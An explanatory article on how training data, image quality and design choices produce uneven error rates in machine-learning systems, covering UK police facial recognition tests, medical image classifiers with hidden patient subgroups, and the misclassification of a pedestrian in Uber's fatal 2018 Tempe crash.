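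At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm missed matches for 2.1% of Asian people, 8.7% of white people and 13.1% of Black people. Asian people had more false matches than white people but fewer missed ones, which happens when all of a group's scores are somewhat high. A higher threshold for that group could bring its errors closer to those of white people. Black people had more errors of both kinds than white people, and changing the threshold can't reduce both.

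### From the test to real searches

A false match in a police search mainly affects the person in the database whom the system wrongly returns. Most false matches belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the groups affected depend partly on whose pictures the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the searches had followed recent arrest figures, in which Asian men are about 7% of the people in the three ethnic groups and white men are 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men then made up 27% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 29%.

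Error rates also depend on whose photographs are in the database. The test database held about 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group. If the 19 million photographs in the real database followed the same arrest figures, it would contain around 440 times as many photographs of white men as the test database did, but only about six times as many of Black women. White men would face many more potential lookalikes than in the test, which could narrow the gap considerably. A test on a balanced database can compare how an algorithm performs on each group, but it cannot measure the error rates that the groups experience in practice.

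Police had to weigh these errors before the public knew about them. They raised the threshold after the laboratory found the differences in 2024, which reduced both false matches and successful ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and, in the same month, lowered the threshold again in response to feedback from police. Forces complained that the higher setting produced fewer potential suspects, according to documents seen by reporters and described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

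In the test, raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost about 7% of the correct ones. Police probably lose more correct matches, because their pictures often come from security cameras and are worse than those in the test. The data regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

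### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory gave the same test to an algorithm from the French company Idemia and described it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Correct matches scored from 3,981 to 18,922, and the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051. Any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 therefore produced no errors for any group.

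To see whether the groups differed underneath, the laboratory also lowered the threshold until errors appeared. The two algorithms score on different scales, but their false match rates are comparable at settings where the overall rate is similar:

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
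| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The differences between ethnic groups were much smaller for Idemia and not statistically significant. Both algorithms searched for the same people among nearly the same photographs, so Cognitec's larger gap must come from the algorithms themselves, though their training data may or may not be the cause. The software's age also matters, since the tested Cognitec version was not the latest. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying it greatly reduced bias in later versions.

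Idemia's perfect score does not guarantee equal treatment in use. Only 60 of the participants were Black women, and even if none of the 60 had a false match, the true share of Black women who would have one could be almost 5%. The wide gap between the scores for correct matches and those for wrong people is some reassurance. But poorer pictures would lower the scores for correct matches, and a database a hundred times as large would probably raise the highest score for a wrong person. When the laboratory set the threshold so high that Idemia missed 5% of correct matches overall, the miss rate was 9.8% for Black women and 4.0% for white men.

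Police had still not switched algorithms when inspectors reviewed their searches in 2026. In August, the Home Office and police chiefs told the data regulator they were dealing with the problem through training, oversight and plans to replace the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The police inspectorate later recommended that the Home Office set up the new national system by December 2027. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, criticised the police for continuing to use an algorithm they know misidentifies people from ethnic minorities more often.

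The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Trained operators check every potential match, and the police treat it as a lead that needs other evidence, but the inspectors found that investigators did not always look for that evidence. A match is not legal proof of identity, yet about a third of the officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, acknowledges in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that police have taken steps against bias, but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

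### Training on different mixes of faces

None of these tests of finished products can isolate the effect of the training data. To do that, researchers have to train the networks themselves, changing the mix of faces while keeping the design the same.

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested whether balanced training data makes face recognition equally accurate for men and women in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They made seven versions of each of two training sets, with different ratios of men to women. They trained a network on each version with each of three loss functions, 42 networks in all, and tested them on three other collections. Equal numbers of men and women did not lead to equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set had more images of men than of women, but that mix did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men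 or on average.

Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Networks trained on a racially balanced set had less even accuracy across groups than networks trained on sets with a larger share of African faces. Training on African faces alone also produced less bias than training on the balanced set.

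Both experiments are evidence against aiming for balanced training data, but the second is also evidence that training data helps cause the gap. Changing the mix of faces changed the gap, and including more African faces narrowed it. This may be because a group whose faces are harder for the network to tell apart needs more examples than the others to reach the same accuracy. The results on women fit this explanation less well, since the gap between men and women narrowed with more images of men, the group with the higher accuracy.

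The accuracy gap between groups can also shrink without the system improving for anyone. If accuracy is 95% for one group and 90% for another, a training set that lowers the first to 90% closes the gap. Worst-group accuracy would still be 90%, which would show the lack of improvement that a measure of the gap alone would miss.

Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) tried 16 racial mixes of training data in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*. They found that a uniform mix did not guarantee equal results either, and that image quality played a crucial part. If one group's images are sharper or better lit, a network may have less to learn from for the other group even when the counts are equal. How much a group's share matters also varies between tasks, as it does in medical imaging.

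### Balanced faces from a generator

Such experiments are difficult with real collections, because researchers can usually balance them only by discarding images of the common groups. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, instead generated a balanced set of about 150,000 captioned images of 15,000 fictional people.

The researchers first trained a model on about 50,000 lists of numbers that a face-matching network had computed from real photographs to represent identity. This model produces new lists for a requested age, race and gender, and an image generator turns each list into a face. Other models then check the faces for visible defects and place each person in about ten scenes.

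To measure balance, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares *p<sub>k</sub>* of the *K* groups and equal shares:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log (K p_k)$$

This measure is 0 when all the groups are the same size. For two groups with shares of 80% and 20%, it is 0.19 using natural logarithms. Averaged over age, race and gender, the generated faces scored 0.048, while four existing collections of real faces scored between 0.449 and 0.576. A classifier assigned the group labels, so its errors affect all these figures.

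The set was now balanced, but it covered some groups poorly. The researchers found that some of the generated people were unusually similar to one another, mostly in combinations of race and age that had been rare in the real photographs. The model had been trained on too few real examples of these groups to generate many different people. Removing the near-duplicates and defective images made the age groups less equal again.

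The same weakness appeared when the researchers prompted Flux.2, an ordinary text-to-image model, for 1,000 faces with descriptions balanced across groups. Its divergence fell from 0.891 to 0.101, but the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour also fell, from 0.257 to 0.201. The distance was 0.751 for 1,000 faces from their own method. A face-matching network produced these distances, and it might be worse at distinguishing people in some groups.

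Karpukhin and colleagues also set out to test whether training on SynthFaces makes face recognition more equal between groups. Even a clear improvement would not contradict the experiments with real photographs. The researchers controlled the number of faces per group, but they also filtered for image quality and for differences between people, and the improvement could come from any of these. A fair test of balance would compare SynthFaces with an unbalanced set made by the same method.

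### Photographs, hair and resemblance

Poor photographs are a well-supported cause of missed matches. NIST points out that too little light can hide the features of dark skin and too much can wash out fair skin. A camera at a fixed height also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. In the 2019 tests, the order of the groups changed with the type of picture. African American and white people had the fewest missed matches in mugshots, which are taken with a standard set-up, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most in the poorer border photographs. Better cameras and lighting could reduce these errors without new training data.

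False matches are harder to attribute to poor photographs. NIST found large differences in false match rates between groups in high-quality portraits, and the National Physical Laboratory found them in clear, mostly frontal pictures.

Hair can change how much of a face is visible to the network. Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are*, compared men and women using only images with equal amounts of visible face. In these images, the higher rate of missed matches for women disappeared and even reversed. They also found that images of two different women tended to be more alike than images of two different men, which might explain why women have more false matches.

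Balancing the training data did not remove the effect of beards on accuracy. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?* (2024), Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer built training sets from people photographed both clean-shaven and bearded, with equal shares of each kind of photograph. Accuracy still differed between clean-shaven and bearded faces. Larger training sets raised accuracy for all facial hairstyles but did not remove the differences. The effect of facial hair also differed between African American and white men, so a test that ignores beards could mistake part of their effect for an effect of race.

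NIST considers resemblance between faces the main cause of false matches. Training data could still contribute, because a matching algorithm measures resemblance using features it learned. Real resemblance probably limits how well any algorithm can tell people apart. In the British tests, for example, identical twins' scores fell within the normal range for photographs of one person. For most other pairs, the British results suggest that the algorithm matters a great deal. Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms compared the same volunteers with nearly the same strangers, but only Cognitec's scored the Black strangers as much more alike than the white ones.

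## Medical images: hidden patient groups and the value of adding their data

Medical image collections usually record a diagnosis for each image but often leave out the scanner, the disease subtype or the treatment the patient has already had. A classifier can therefore fail on a group of patients that nobody has thought to check. Developers who know about a group still have to decide whether more images of it are worth the cost, and the experiments with balanced face data showed that representing groups equally in the training data does not guarantee the same accuracy for each.

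Researchers often judge medical classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pneumonia detectors still work at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from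 inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The detectors were DenseNet-121 networks, which have 121 layers, pretrained on ImageNet. Their AUCs were:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
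| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals has an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai and 0.733 on NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Its AUC on the combined test set is higher, at 0.931, because that set also allows pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. In such a pair, the X-ray with pneumonia usually comes from Mount Sinai, so a network that recognises the hospital can rank the pair correctly without finding any disease.

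Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia by ignoring the images and scoring every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861. A rough calculation from the overall rates gives nearly the same figure. About 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. If we randomly pair an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so that the hospital score ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half, so the total is about 0.86.

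A network can easily learn to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not remove the shortcut, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

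Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network identified whether images from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates causes the shortcut, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the rate at each hospital changed:

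| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the detector did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. With unequal rates, its AUC was higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Unequal rates may have made the detector worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

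Each hospital supplied half the patients in all five datasets, so balancing the number of patients did not prevent the shortcut. Giving both hospitals the same rate of disease prevented it. Pooling data from several hospitals may still be worthwhile, since the network trained on data from both had the highest AUC in Indiana (0.815), though again the margins of error overlap.

Performance still varied between hospitals in recent tests. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays from Stanford. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was 0.920 on a Spanish collection, 0.835 on the NIH collection and 0.787 on one from Boston. The problem therefore persists with current datasets, although the network design is the same as in 2018. Larger pretrained models also have performance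 gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, describes evaluations in which these gaps were larger for some combinations of attributes, including among Black women.

### A treatment that gives away the diagnosis

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. A pneumothorax detector is most useful for patients who do not have a drain yet, because untreated cases can be fatal.

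*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no drain. The researchers then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a visible drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

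The model probably used the drain as a shortcut, since a drain is easier to see than a thin line of air and nearly always accompanies the diagnosis. The comparison doesn't prove this, because cases with drains were also more common in the data and had more reliable labels. A stronger test would be to erase the drain from an X-ray and check whether the score falls.

To remove such a shortcut, developers would need more images of untreated patients, and also of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

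### Subtypes that share one label

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the wider problem hidden stratification: a single label covers several visually or medically distinct subtypes. This is like training on "dog" without recording the breeds, except that the training data may include all the subtypes.

One hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone (cervical fractures). Rarity alone does not explain these misses, because the detector found 95.7% of the 29 fractures just below the hip joint, the rarest type.

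Another network sorted X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands into "normal" and "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, such as screws, which appeared in only 11% of the images, but 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43%. One likely reason is that only 60% of the images with joint disease were labeled abnormal, so the network was often trained to classify the disease as normal. Adding more images labeled the same way would add more of the same errors.

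### Skin lesions on dark skin

Most images in public collections of skin images show light skin, and most show cancers or similar growths. The Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) test set contains 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. The photographs fall into three groups by Fitzpatrick type, which describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and is only a rough guide to skin colour.

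Daneshjou and colleagues presented the collection in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). Existing classifiers had lower AUCs on DDI than on their original test sets, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. One classifier, DeepDerm, was trained on images from the same clinics as DDI, so a change of clinic is less likely to explain its drop. Another, ModelDerm, did about as well on the darkest skin as on the lightest when the diseases were common, so a gap between skin tones is not inevitable.

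Fine-tuning (training an existing network further on new images) reduced the gap. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) repeated this result with networks first trained on ISIC 2019, a large public archive. It also found that the networks did worse on lesions whose colour contrasted little with the surrounding skin, and that fine-tuning narrowed this gap too. Some of the apparent effect of skin tone may therefore be an effect of contrast.

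Exposure to dark skin alone may not explain the improvement from fine-tuning, because the network also saw DDI's diseases, cameras and labelling method. A fairer test would fine-tune one network on DDI images of light skin and another on the same number of DDI images of dark skin, then compare how well the two perform on images of dark skin.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, reports a pooled AUC that is 0.07 lower on darker skin. It attributes the difference to imbalanced training data, but the pooled difference alone cannot establish that cause.

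In September 2026, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, compared skin tone with another gap in coverage, missing diseases. They tested four pretrained networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained on 35,346 images of cancers and other growths, two had learned from a wide range of skin images and text (DermLIP and MONET), and one had learned from general photographs (DINOv3). The researchers froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its features. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for each class:

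| Network | Familiar growths | Mostly other skin conditions | Gap between skin-tone groups on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer-trained network was the best on growths and the worst on other conditions such as eczema and infections. It scored 0.21 on those other conditions, barely above the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven categories. On DDI, the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

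These results support adding more kinds of disease, but they do not show that skin tone is unimportant. The DDI test groups had only 55 to 77 images each, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst of three groups even if the network were equally accurate on all of them. The DDI task also has two classes rather than seven or eight, so the columns are not on the same scale. The type of picture changed along with the diseases, from dermatoscope close-ups to ordinary photographs.

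Kunwor and colleagues also checked whether the frozen features grouped images of the same condition together. They measured what share of each image's ten nearest neighbours showed the same condition. On the unfamiliar conditions, this share exceeded chance by 6 percentage points for the cancer-trained network and by 23 for DermLIP. This grouping affected how much new data helped. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 and the cancer-trained network 0.19.

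### Changing one group's share

Unlike these comparisons, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of having more images from one group. It keeps the number of fine-tuning images fixed and changes only which group they come from.

The researchers first trained a network on a random part of a dataset. They then made 11 fine-tuning sets, across which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, with the other group making up the rest. They did this for many attributes, including sex, age, race and type of scanner, and repeated each experiment nine times. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with 22,353 fine-tuning images. Another was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, with 3,184 images. They also ran experiments on coloured digits and online comments.

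For each group, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against share. The slope is the number of points that accuracy gains as the share rises from 0 to 100%, and the table gives the average for the two groups:

| Attribute | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: race | −0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Chest X-rays: sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays: age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
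| Chest X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays: frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions: age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Skin lesions: sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions: place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin lesions: source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |

On chest X-rays, the network did about equally well on patients of either sex whether all or none of the fine-tuning images came from that sex. On skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on one source of images when it had trained on no images from that source. Age and sex mattered more for skin lesions than for X-rays, so the same attribute can be important in one task and not in another. The skin dataset has no labels for skin tone, so the experiment does not show how much skin tone matters.

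Three common explanations did not account for the differences. A group's share did not matter more when the group had been rare in the first round of training. Groups that the network initially did badly on, or whose rate of disease was unusual, did not consistently benefit either, although both factors correlated with the effect in some datasets.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained network's internal (latent) features for that group differ from those for other groups. A network can learn from X-rays of men how to recognize fluid around the lungs in women if the features are similar for both. If frontal and side views have different features, it has to learn each view separately.

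In the simple example of the coloured digits, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones. It could ignore whether a digit was red or green, but it had to recognise the digit itself. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on red digits hardly depended on their share of the fine-tuning set, while accuracy on digits below 5 dropped sharply when the set contained few of them.

To measure how differently a network represents two groups, the researchers used the total variation distance. For two distributions of features, *μ* and *ν*, it is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any region *S*:

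$$\text{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S |\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

The separation measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It compares groups within each label, such as men with the disease versus women with the disease, so a difference in disease rates would not count as separation.

Their theorem concerns two classifiers that use the same fixed features and differ only in their last layer. The fine-tuning sets for the two layers differ only in the shares of the groups. There are two possible labels, the test data stay the same, and accuracy means the average of the accuracies on the two labels. If the distance between the groups is at most *ε* for each label, then for either group *a*:

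$$|\text{Acc}_1(a)-\text{Acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1-\text{Acc}_2|$$

The left side is the change in the group's accuracy, and the last term is the change in overall accuracy. For instance, if *ε* = 0.03 and the overall accuracies are 80% and 81%, a group's accuracy can change by at most 7 points.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A last layer divides the space of features into a region it labels "disease" and a region it labels "healthy". Its accuracy on sick patients is the probability that their features fall in the first region.
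2. The groups' probabilities differ by at most *ε* for every region, so each group's accuracy is within *ε* of the overall accuracy.
3. This holds for both classifiers. Going from one classifier's accuracy on the group to the other's therefore adds *ε* twice, plus the change in overall accuracy.

An invented example with two features shows why separation can matter. Suppose frontal X-rays of healthy patients cluster at (0, 0) and those of sick patients at (2, 0). A last layer trained only on frontal views would label an image "sick" if its first feature is above 1. If side views form the same two clusters, *ε* is 0 and the rule works for them too.

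Suppose side views cluster at (2, 4) for healthy patients and (4, 4) for sick ones. The distance is 1, and the same rule labels every side view "sick". If trained on both views, the layer could learn to label an image "sick" when the first feature minus half the second is above 1, which works for all four clusters. The share of side views in the training data therefore matters a great deal.

### What the theorem leaves open

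The theorem guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but it does not prove the other half of the hypothesis, that the share matters when separation is high. If the side views in the example clustered at (0, 4) and (2, 4), the distance would still be 1, but the rule learned from frontal views would already classify them correctly.

The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it covers training only the last layer. The largest effects came from fine-tuning the whole network, which can change the features. For the source of skin images, the slope was 12.9 points with the whole network but only 2.0 with the last layer alone.

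The distance is hard to measure in practice. Alloula and colleagues calculated it for one feature at a time and took the average, which can miss differences in how features combine. Small samples, by contrast, make groups look further apart than they are. On the skin images, even two randomly chosen groups had a distance above 0.25, so the limit on the change in accuracy was more than 50 points and of little use.

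The evidence for the rest of the hypothesis is experimental. Groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data, whether the researchers retrained the last layer, fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. In another test, they penalised separation during the first round of training. The distance between groups fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 1.0 point to zero. This suggests that separation is a cause of the sensitivity, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have affected more than just separation.

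The measure could still help developers decide which images to collect. On two large models pretrained on more than a million images, balancing the type of view or scanning procedure raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing sex or race had little effect. But the researchers warn against using such results as a reason not to collect data on marginalised groups. They compared only broad categories, such as white and non-white patients, and this could hide differences within each category.

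### An earlier formula for group shares

Alloula and colleagues build on *Representation Matters* (2021), in which Rolf and colleagues described a group's loss with a formula:

$$\ell_g = \sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p_g} + \tau_g^2 n^{-q_g} + \delta_g$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images from the group and *n* is the total number. The first term falls as the group's images increase, the second falls as images of any kind increase, and *δ<sub>g</sub>* is the loss that remains however much data there is. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the group's images halves the first term.

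Rolf and colleagues also found that the best mix of groups varied and was not necessarily balanced. But every group in their experiments benefited to some extent from a larger share. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the formula to groups that did not benefit, the estimates were extremely unstable. The formula also cannot describe a group with no images, because its first term becomes infinite when *n<sub>g</sub>* is zero. Yet some groups in the later experiments did well without any of their own data.

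The formula estimates how much more data would help, but fitting it requires training many models on datasets of different sizes. Latent separation can show which groups to look at first and needs only one pretrained model, but it does not give the best mix of data.

### Finding failing groups without records

All these experiments require knowing which group each image belongs to. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by clustering images with similar internal features and comparing error rates between the clusters. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. But the method did not separate the subtypes in the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

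Internal features might miss problems caused by the scanner, because training tends to discard details that don't help predict the label. Halimi and colleagues at the medical imaging company AZmed therefore grouped X-rays by properties of the image itself. They used a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves capture broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves capture edges and noise. They calculated the average strength of the waves at each frequency in each X-ray, then grouped X-rays in which strength varied with frequency in a similar way.

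They combined all the clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of unusual images. In seven of nine tests on hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC was lower for this group than for the whole test set. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the group's AUC was 0.645, compared with 0.835 overall. Dividing the same images by age, sex or view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so comparing results across these usual categories would not have revealed the problem.

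The group may have been small, which would make its AUC uncertain. In the other two tests, the group's AUC was higher than average, so an unusual profile is a reason to check an image but does not prove that the classifier will fail. The researchers could not explain the poor results by visible or demographic differences. A hospital could use the method to flag images for review but would not know which kind of image to collect.

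CAPRA, a method that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, describe, produces groups with names. It works in three steps:

1. Networks estimate attributes such as the patient's age band or the image quality from the picture itself.
2. A small set of images with real records serves to correct the estimated probabilities.
3. Further training gives more weight to images from groups with high error rates, as long as the estimates for those groups are reliable.

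Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on images of retinas, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 cases. The best result on skin lesions rose from 39.1% to 49.4%, which is still low. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where adding CAPRA lowered accuracy from 77.7%, the best result for those images, to 74.5%.

CAPRA can find only groups defined by attributes its developers chose in advance, and it needs real records for some of the images. If nobody had listed chest drains as an attribute, CAPRA would have had no category for them. Clustering might still have separated the patients with chest drains, but a radiologist would have had to work out what they had in common.

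## Road users that driving systems failed to recognise

A driving system has to find every road user in view, label each one and predict where it will go. The first two steps are called object detection, and a network typically does them by drawing a box around each object and labelling it. A wrong label can cause a wrong prediction. In the best-documented example, a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software repeatedly changed its label for a woman pushing a bicycle and never labelled her a pedestrian.

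### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

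The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

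Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history. The design also gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing the road. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. These are the labels and paths it recorded for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
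|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
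| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

After most changes of label, the software treated the woman as a new, motionless object because it had no earlier positions from which to calculate her speed. When a label lasted a little longer, the software applied the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It never predicted that she would walk across the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her.

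### Recognition, prediction, braking and supervision

It is unclear why the software mislabelled her. A person pushing a bicycle combines two familiar things in one outline, and networks can fail on new combinations, as they did with object categories and viewpoints in experiments by Madan and colleagues. But the NTSB does not say how often people pushing bicycles appeared in Uber's training data. The recorded labels also came from lidar and radar, so the crash is not direct evidence of how the software classified photographs.

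Even after the software mislabelled the woman as a bicycle, the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted that the "bicycle" would cross the road. It first applied that label 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. Given its speed and the limits on its automatic braking, the car would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop. The software had three seconds of measurements of her position on which to base the prediction, but it discarded them, which was a separate failure from mislabelling her.

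The braking rules removed the last chance to slow down. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained when it recognised the emergency. It was also designed to wait one second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

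The operator should have been the final safeguard, but a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It names her distraction as the probable cause and lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate safety management, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

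The investigators did not include the recognition error in the probable cause, but they criticised Uber for not managing the risk of such errors. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they had met people crossing there, and operator training included dummies that crossed the road. More pictures of such pedestrians might have improved the system's labels, but would not have added crossing to the goals it could assign them.

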